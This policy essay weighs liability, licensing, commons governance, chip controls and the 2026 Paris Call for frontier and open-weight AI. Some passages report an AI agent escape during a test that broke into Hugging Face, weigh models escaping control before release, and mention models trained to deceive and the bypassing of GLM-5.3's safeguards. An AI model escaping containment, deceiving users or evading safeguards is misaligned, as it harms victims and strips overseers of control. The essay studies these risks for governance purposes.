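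These tests may overstate the danger. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders trying to stop the attack. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3 drew on code it had memorised in about 80 per cent of the successful runs the company examined, so it might do worse on unfamiliar software. These studies show that open release gives criminals a capable tool with few obstacles, but none of them counts real attacks, so they don't show how much extra damage criminals do with it.

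There is less evidence on biological weapons. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained copies to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and hacking. The copies still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its own threshold for high risk. They may have offered slightly more help with biology than existing open models. Open models have improved much since then, and AISI warns that its hacking results can't be used to judge other abilities. The worry is that an open model will reach the level at which developers of closed models added biological safeguards in 2025, but without lasting safeguards of its own.

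Open models also help defenders, as GLM-5.2 did when Hugging Face investigated the July break-in. Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told The Next Web that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI called this overstated because a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, can't change tactics in a week.

Open models have other benefits that don't depend on that argument. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to an AI company, and AISI needs access to weights for some of its safety research. Open models also put pressure on prices. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.4 mini in five of seven tests, and that the coding company Cursor built its own model on a Chinese open one. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests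 that America's frontier-model strategy could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative.

Bateman and colleagues would restrict the release of only a few models with unusually dangerous abilities, and the newer evidence supports that position better than a general ban. The marginal risk of a release also depends on which models are already public. Amazon published Ergo on 1 December 2026, four weeks after Moonshot published the higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro. Unless Ergo is better than Kimi at something dangerous, an American authority would have prevented little harm by refusing its release.

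### Licences, hosts and staged access

Open release fails Ostrom's tests of monitoring and graduated sanctions, because the publisher can't see how people use the model or take it away from someone who misuses it. An openly released model is therefore an open-access resource, even if a community built it.

Publishers and other companies can restore parts of a boundary, most simply through licence terms. BLOOM's developers released it under a "Responsible AI" licence that prohibits some harmful uses. Such terms may influence a company with lawyers and a reputation, but they are unlikely to deter someone planning to break into a shipping firm, who is already willing to break the law. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of its model, under the permissive MIT licence, which doesn't restrict use.

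Hosting platforms have more practical power. A site such as Hugging Face can remove files, ban accounts that upload dangerous models, or require users to register. These measures work mainly against people who publish through the site, because once a popular model is online, somebody can upload a copy elsewhere.

Cloud companies may be better placed to control how open models are used, because the largest ones need a lot of hardware. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would take up 1.1 terabytes, far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold. Many users will therefore rent computers, and Garrido-Merchán cites research suggesting that cloud companies could keep records of use and enforce rules. But this advantage shrinks as smaller models improve. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance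 within a year or less.

The last option is to give a few users access before releasing the weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners had access during that time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary hold with OpenAI and Anthropic's permanent requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models.

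For those two weeks Z.ai knew who its users were and could have excluded any of them. It still wasn't running a commons, because Z.ai made the rules and its partners had no vote. The delay was also too short to solve the problem, since Fasano and colleagues could still bypass the safeguards in September. Holding the model back until defenders had repaired the most serious flaws it could find would be more useful. The developer would also lose more users, so few companies are likely to wait that long without a legal duty.

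### Courts and markets abroad

Chinese companies publish the strongest open models, so Americans or Europeans harmed by one may have to sue a company in China. They would first need a court with authority over that company. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the US Supreme Court ruled that a New Jersey worker couldn't sue a British manufacturer in New Jersey over a machine that had injured his hand, because the company hadn't aimed its business at that state. A developer that puts a model online for anyone to download could make a similar argument.

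If the victims won, they would still have to collect the money. Chinese courts have enforced some American judgments, but no treaty requires them to do so. The company might also be unable to pay. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, so a judgment for the shipping firms' $2 billion loss would equal 19 years of revenue at that level. Investors valued the company at about $65 billion in July 2026, but an American court couldn't easily reach that wealth. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, but he accepts that it may not be feasible.

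A government can more easily bar a model from its market, as the proposals from Hassabis and Hadfield would allow. Such rules work well against a foreign company that wants American customers. They would also stop a law-abiding American firm from building products on an unapproved open model. But they would do little about an intruder who downloads the model in secret, so the country could lose much of the benefit of open models while still facing most of the risk from crime.

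Developers could also move to countries with weaker laws. Weil concedes that liability alone doesn't solve this problem, and neither does a licence that applies only to training inside one country. A developer that sells access can't completely escape a country's law by moving, because the law can cover every model sold to customers there, wherever the developer trained it. A developer that gives its weights away doesn't need those customers, so it has less to lose by moving.

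### Harm through faster competition

Weil wants liability at the centre of AI governance, but he admits that courts can't deal with one of the most important effects of open release. Suppose Meta publishes a model and Chinese developers learn enough from it to move closer to the frontier. OpenAI then feels pressure to move faster and take less care, and releases a system that injures people. The victims might be able to sue OpenAI, but Weil thinks no court could plausibly hold Meta liable, because its decision to publish is too remote from the injury. He concludes that governments may need to regulate open release directly.

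The same pressure limits how strict a country can be with its own closed developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer. If the required lead is always larger than the current one, the argument will rule out every slowdown. Qian also thinks that China's advantages in electricity, data and talent matter less than Americans fear, because its developers lack advanced chips.

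### Control of chips and rented computers

Governments can control chips more easily than weights. Garrido-Merchán cites research describing computing power as detectable, countable and easy to withhold, with only a few companies able to make the most advanced chips. But Chinese developers have been able to rent chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia without importing them.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to restrict this by requiring a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Z.ai has delayed its releases because it has less access to chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. American developers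 are also making it harder to train rival models on their models' answers. Tom's Hardware estimates that together these restrictions could widen the gap from between three and six months to about nine.

At nine months, the account screening in the shipping example would just pay for itself. The best open model would then probably be American, since Ergo is about six months behind, and an American licensing law could cover Ergo's successors. Chip controls could therefore make a domestic licence more effective, although they can't restrict weights that are already public. The controls also slow harmless Chinese research as well as dangerous models, and give Chinese companies a reason to find other suppliers. DeepSeek is already adapting its software to Huawei's chips.

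### What the Paris Call adds

International agreement could fill some of these gaps, because a developer would gain less by moving if most countries had similar rules. On 9 November 2026, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). The signatories promised to develop a common approach to evaluating advanced models, share information and build early-warning systems.

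Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), citing the French presidency's account, adds that developers promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. The evaluations should cover misuse and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go in a public directory. The presidency gave no timetable and mentioned no penalties. The promise to interrupt models would have little effect on those with published weights, because a developer can shut down only the copies on its own servers.

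Early warning is more promising. If the developer of a closed model found that it could break into a common type of hospital software, the developer could tell every signatory government while open models were still some months behind. Those governments could then press hospitals to fix the flaw before criminals had a similar tool.

The 2026 Call's list of signatories is a bigger weakness than its wording. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories, and nor were Google, Meta, Amazon, Moonshot AI, Z.ai or DeepSeek. China did support a Paris summit statement in February 2025, as one of 58 countries on a list published by Canada's Prime Minister's Office (2025). BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation* reports that the United States and Britain refused to sign that statement. The Call remains open to others, but for now it binds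 none of the companies behind the leading open models. A treaty on chips or foreign judgments would depend above all on the United States and China.

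## Which model fits which risk and which actor

Until the United States and China join such agreements, each country has to choose its own rules. The best choice depends mainly on five properties of the risk.

- **Size.** What counts is the harm compared with the company's means. If a court awarded $10 million for each death, about 13,000 deaths would use up the $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in June. Victims of anything larger would mostly go unpaid.
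- **Reversibility.** Money can replace a server but can't bring back the dead, so irreversible harm strengthens the case for acting beforehand.
- **Traceability.** A lawsuit needs a defendant, so it works best when victims can trace the harm to one actor.
- **Testability.** A licence is worth having only if officials can tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. Otherwise they will hold up good models or approve bad ones.
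- **Victims.** A few people with large losses have good reason to sue. If everybody loses a little, hardly anyone will.

Shavell's conditions for liability already cover whether the company can pay damages and how likely it is to be sued. The case for licences depends more on whether the harm can be reversed and whether the risk can be tested for. A commons fits best when many people both contribute to a resource and depend on it.

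### Six risks compared

| Risk | Beyond the company's means? | Reversible? | Traceable to one actor? | Can a test predict it? | Victims | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot harms a user | No | Sometimes | Usually | Partly | Few | Liability | Safety rules without a licence |
| An agent damages another organisation's systems | Rarely | Mostly | If someone keeps records | Partly | Few | Liability | Rules on containment, records and reporting |
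| A closed model helps a mass-casualty attack | Yes | No | Often | Fairly well | Many | A licence for release | Liability |
| A model escapes control before release | Possibly | Only at first | If the developer notices | Poorly | Possibly everyone | A licence for training and internal use | Strict liability |
| Public knowledge declines | Unknown | Slowly | No | No | Everyone | A commons | A levy on developers |
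| Power and income gather in a few companies | No court could set a sum | With difficulty | To a few companies | No | Everyone | Taxes and competition law | A commons |

Liability suits chatbot injuries because the company can pay and its records usually show what the chatbot wrote. A family sees only its own conversations, but state officials can ask for more. In June 2026, a coalition of attorneys general was seeking a wide range of data on how OpenAI's software engages users, according to The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners*. Someone who gives most weight to the deaths could reasonably put safety rules first for known dangers, such as a teenager asking about suicide, because a developer can test thousands of simulated conversations before release. Liability also covers dangers nobody has thought to test for.

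The break-in at Hugging Face is an example of damage by an agent. OpenAI could pay, and Hugging Face could rebuild its machines, but Hugging Face didn't know whom to blame until OpenAI came forward. A rule requiring developers to keep records and report escapes would therefore help victims sue, and it would also prevent some harm. For hospitals and power grids, where a few hours' interruption can kill people, a reasonable person would put containment rules first.

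The risk that a model could help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack is the clearest case for a licence. The harm is irreversible and too large for the company to pay for, and testers can look for a specific ability without predicting everything users will do. A licence would be less useful if the tests were unreliable or an equally capable open model were likely within months. But the company still couldn't pay for the harm, and even Weil would leave the most extreme risks to public oversight.

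For escapes before release, licensing comes first and strict liability second. A release test is too late to prevent such an escape, and in July the model escaped during a test. Inspectors can still check whether the test machines are isolated, whether anyone is watching and whether staff can stop a run quickly, all without predicting what the model will do. Strict liability comes second because the developer still has the model and knows most about it. This order assumes that a much worse escape is likely enough to matter, which can't be determined from past incidents. Someone who thinks July's break-in was typical would put liability first, since OpenAI could easily pay for that damage.

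No court could trace an unwritten Stack Overflow answer to one company. Contributors to such sites are well placed to decide what the sites need, so Ostrom's principles apply more directly to these sites than to frontier models. A levy on AI developers could pay for hosting and editing. Someone who thinks chatbots mainly replace routine questions might do nothing for now, because the evidence of a general decline in shared knowledge is weak.

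Courts don't treat concentrated power as an injury to compensate, and a company can gain it lawfully. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. It also reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 50 times the cost of the shared university model in the earlier example, so a commons would struggle to compete at the frontier. Governments can apply taxes and competition law to the companies that already exist. Someone who cares more about who makes the decisions than about who gets the money might rank common ownership first, but would have to explain how to pay for it.

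### Where other writers disagree

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe a "pluralist" group of writers who match each liability instrument to the harm it handles best, and they place their own case studies in that group. They share the view that danger begins during development, and warn that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods where regulators can't see them.

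Under one proposal for catastrophic risks, a federal body would certify developers' safety practices, and a cap on liability, like the one in the Price-Anderson Act, could persuade developers to take part. A cap is a poor fit for the two risks that call for a licence because it weakens deterrence where the damage is largest. A voluntary certificate also gives officials no power to stop a developer.

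Kierans and colleagues would hold companies to a stricter standard on misuse than Ball's liability shield would. They want AI companies to answer for misuse of their systems, much as nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by outsiders if their security was inadequate. They also cite work by Murray that connects deliberate misuse with "risk-owner" models from finance. Making someone answer for each risk could improve a company's decisions, but it wouldn't let anyone outside the company refuse a release, so it would work better alongside a licence than in place of one.

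### Companies, universities and publishers

A large developer trains the model, controls its safeguards and holds the records, so both licences and liability should apply to it first. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. ARI also says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. It wants the government to set binding standards, and it opposes giving companies legal protection merely for complying. Anthropic (2026) also opposes such protection in its Advanced AI Framework.

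That position matters because regulatory laws don't always help victims. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that the Illinois bill, which has since become law, gives private individuals no right to sue under it, so victims still need tort law.

Start-ups usually own too little to pay for a serious accident, but a full licence might cost them more than the risk justifies. The California, New York and Illinois laws all define a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), so smaller developers escape the heaviest duties. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the computing threshold counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. A start-up that adapts somebody else's frontier model might therefore have a few duties.

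Ordinary liability, with compulsory insurance for risky work, suits most start-ups and fine-tuners. A fine-tuner that removes a model's safeguards or adds a dangerous ability should face the same pre-release check as the original developer, because it has in effect made a new dangerous model.

Deployers know how they use a model and who might get hurt, so they should be liable for careless use. But there are too many uses to license each one. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, illustrate this problem with HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected important decisions about people. They argue that an employer might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's software chooses who sees the ad.

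Negligence law is more flexible, and deployers can't satisfy it just by copying each other. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner careless because the boat had no working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly went without one. A court could also find a hospital negligent for never checking its AI system's advice, even if other hospitals didn't check either.

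Universities can rarely afford frontier training, so shared public computing would help them more than a lighter licence. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) finds that only New York's law expressly excludes accredited universities doing academic research. In the other two states, a rich private university that trained a frontier model might count as a large developer because of its tuition and hospital revenue. Anthropic's framework avoids this by counting only revenue from AI.

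A research exemption should end when a university publishes a dangerous model's weights. Every publisher should face the same check before release and liability afterwards. To avoid burdening harmless research, the check could apply only to models with dangerous abilities that no public model already has.

### The state as developer and customer

Governments also build and buy AI systems, and lawsuits and licences constrain them less than they constrain companies. If the US military ordered a hacking model from a developer and the model damaged an American hospital's computers, sovereign immunity would prevent the hospital from suing the federal government without the government's consent. Congress gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which allows claims for harm caused by careless government employees. But the Act excludes policy decisions, wartime combat and harm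 suffered abroad.

Weil's two main remedies, punitive damages and strict liability, would also fail. The Act rules out punitive damages. In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a suit over property damage from a military aircraft's sonic boom, the Supreme Court held that the Act doesn't permit strict liability for dangerous activities.

The hospital could sue the developer instead, but the developer might use the government contractor defence. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash because he couldn't get out through the escape hatch. The Supreme Court decided that a military supplier can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. An AI developer could have trouble showing that the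 specifications were reasonably precise, because nobody can describe in advance exactly how a trained model will behave. It's unclear how strictly courts would apply that condition to a model.

Licensing has a different weakness when a government agency wants to use the model, because the government would be licensing itself. A president can often direct both that agency and the one that is supposed to check it. A fine would only move public money from one account to another. Lawmakers also tend to leave security work out of such rules. The EU AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

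Some outside checks remain. Congress can withhold money and demand testimony, inspectors general can investigate their own departments, and courts can hear constitutional claims. Suppliers can also sue, as Anthropic did on 9 March 2026 over the Pentagon's designation, according to the Miami Herald. But secrecy weakens all these checks, and most work only after something has gone wrong.

Nuclear weapons oversight offers a precedent for government AI. The US Department of Energy oversees safety at its own weapons plants, but in 1988 Congress created an independent board to inspect them. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board publishes recommendations, which the energy secretary must accept or publicly reject. A similar board for government AI, with security clearances and a legal right to see the models, could make a known danger much harder to ignore, though it couldn't stop a project.

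### Regulating companies or their models

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier rules should apply to large developers as organisations rather than to particular models or uses. They begin with OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which beat other frontier models at mathematics and programming because OpenAI had trained it to work through a question before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also outperformed many frontier models in those subjects. Yet OpenAI almost certainly trained o1-mini with too little computing power for it to have fallen under SB 1047, the vetoed California bill.

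They also think computing power will become harder to count. A developer may use a lot of it to generate artificial training data or on a training run that fails, and legislators would have to decide whether either use counts. If a covered model produces a method for training its successor with less computing power, the successor may fall below the threshold. States might resolve these problems differently and so cover different models.

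Some dangers don't come from any single model. Spies might steal a training method from a careless developer. A developer might run hundreds of small models together, each too small for the law to cover. It might also own a capable agent that lacks secret knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has it, and the two could be dangerous together. The July break-in supports this argument, because 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and much of the failure lay in how OpenAI contained and monitored them.

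Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drugs with banks. Regulators can approve a drug itself because a properly made pill rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. With banks, they supervise the company, since its mistakes can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. Frontier developers are more like banks because they keep changing their models and the systems around them. A company-based law could require regular reports on dangerous abilities in anything the developer trains, stores or runs. Nobody would then have to decide how large an update must be before it counts as a new model. The need to make that decision was one of Guha and colleagues' objections to licensing.

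A use-based rule that applied only to customers would put the duty on the wrong party when a developer has trained a model that deceives people, because customers can't detect this. This is a good argument for making developers responsible for what happens during training and deployers responsible for their own choices.

The company is the better target for rules on security, internal use and monitoring. But Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that an authority would still have to judge individual models before a dangerous release. They leave open how strict the rules should be, from disclosure to supervision like that of nuclear plants. Anthropic's framework includes one way to combine regulation of companies and models. If a developer broke certain rules, an agency could seek to bar it from deploying more covered models until it had corrected the problem.

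Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company might divide its research among subsidiaries to stay below a spending threshold, but there are few frontier developers, and banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one. The second, more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer to this, though they recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. This objection has become stronger since they wrote in 2025, because by December 2026 the best open model was about three months behind the frontier on general ability.

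### Choosing a threshold

Any such law must specify which developers it covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats a threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. Each of the four main candidate thresholds would miss some developers.

| Threshold | Example | A developer it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 10^26 operations in three US states; 10^25 in the EU | DeepSeek, if the count covers only V4 Pro's main training |
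| Revenue | More than $500 million in the previous year | Safe Superintelligence, which had no product in July 2026 |
| Research spending | More than $1 billion a year | DeepSeek, on its costs in early 2026 |
| Capability | Classified US tests of hacking ability | A company whose model is dangerous in biology but poor at hacking |

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained its V4 Pro model on 33 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and that the model uses 49 billion parameters for each token. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the main training took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold of 10^25. Later training might take the total past that threshold, but to reach 10^26 it would have to use more than nine times as much computation as the main training.

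A fixed threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the first model above 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. This growth weakens the argument in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) that a computing threshold works well because only a few companies can do frontier training, and only once or twice a year.

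Officials would also have to trust the figures that developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical way to check them. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that no existing computing threshold creates duties based on the computing power used to run a model, a gap that Bengio and colleagues also pointed out.

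Revenue is easier to check in a company's accounts, but it measures sales rather than danger. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that Safe Superintelligence had no product but expected to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. By late August it had raised $7 billion and might have been about to unveil a model, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). New York's original bill would have covered developers that spent more than $100 million a year on computing, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. That test could cover a company with no sales.

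A revenue threshold also takes effect too late. DeepSeek's revenue was only $70.7 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek's Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July*. The Information's *DeepSeek's Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion* reports that sales later reached a rate of $1 billion a year. Even if DeepSeek sustained that rate from August to December, its revenue for the year would be about $487 million. A $500 million threshold based on the previous year's revenue would then not cover DeepSeek in 2027, unless sales kept growing or its affiliates' revenue made up the difference.

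Research spending gives earlier warning, because a developer spends the money before it has anything to sell. Anthropic spends $1 billion on computing about every nine days at its third-quarter rate. But it spent only $433 million on computing in all of 2023, so the $1 billion threshold might have missed even Anthropic then. DeepSeek lost about 715 million yuan on revenue of 475 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek's first seven-month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan*, so its costs were about 1.19 billion yuan, or $177 million. Even if all of that went on research, it would be far below $1 billion a year, though the figure may leave out some spending on equipment.

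A capability threshold tracks the danger most closely, but it can't apply until there is a model to test, and it depends on what the testers look for. The think tank IAPS notes that President Trump's June order doesn't say which factors will determine the models it covers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that developers have limited ability to challenge a classified decision. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a developer might avoid looking for dangerous abilities if finding one would bring it under the law.

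Combining thresholds can help, depending on how legislators combine them. Anthropic's framework covers only developers that meet both a computing threshold of 10^25 operations and the test of AI revenue or research spending described earlier. On the figures above, DeepSeek would have met neither in early 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) raises the possibility of several thresholds, where meeting any one would be enough for a developer to be covered.

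That approach suits light duties, such as registering a model and reporting incidents, because they would be little burden to a harmless developer covered by mistake. Regular inspections could apply above a spending threshold, since the largest developers can afford them and do most of the risky internal work. Whether a model needs a licence for release should depend on its capability, regardless of the developer's size. DeepSeek would then have to register early if it wanted American customers, but would need permission to release a model in America only if tests found a dangerous ability.
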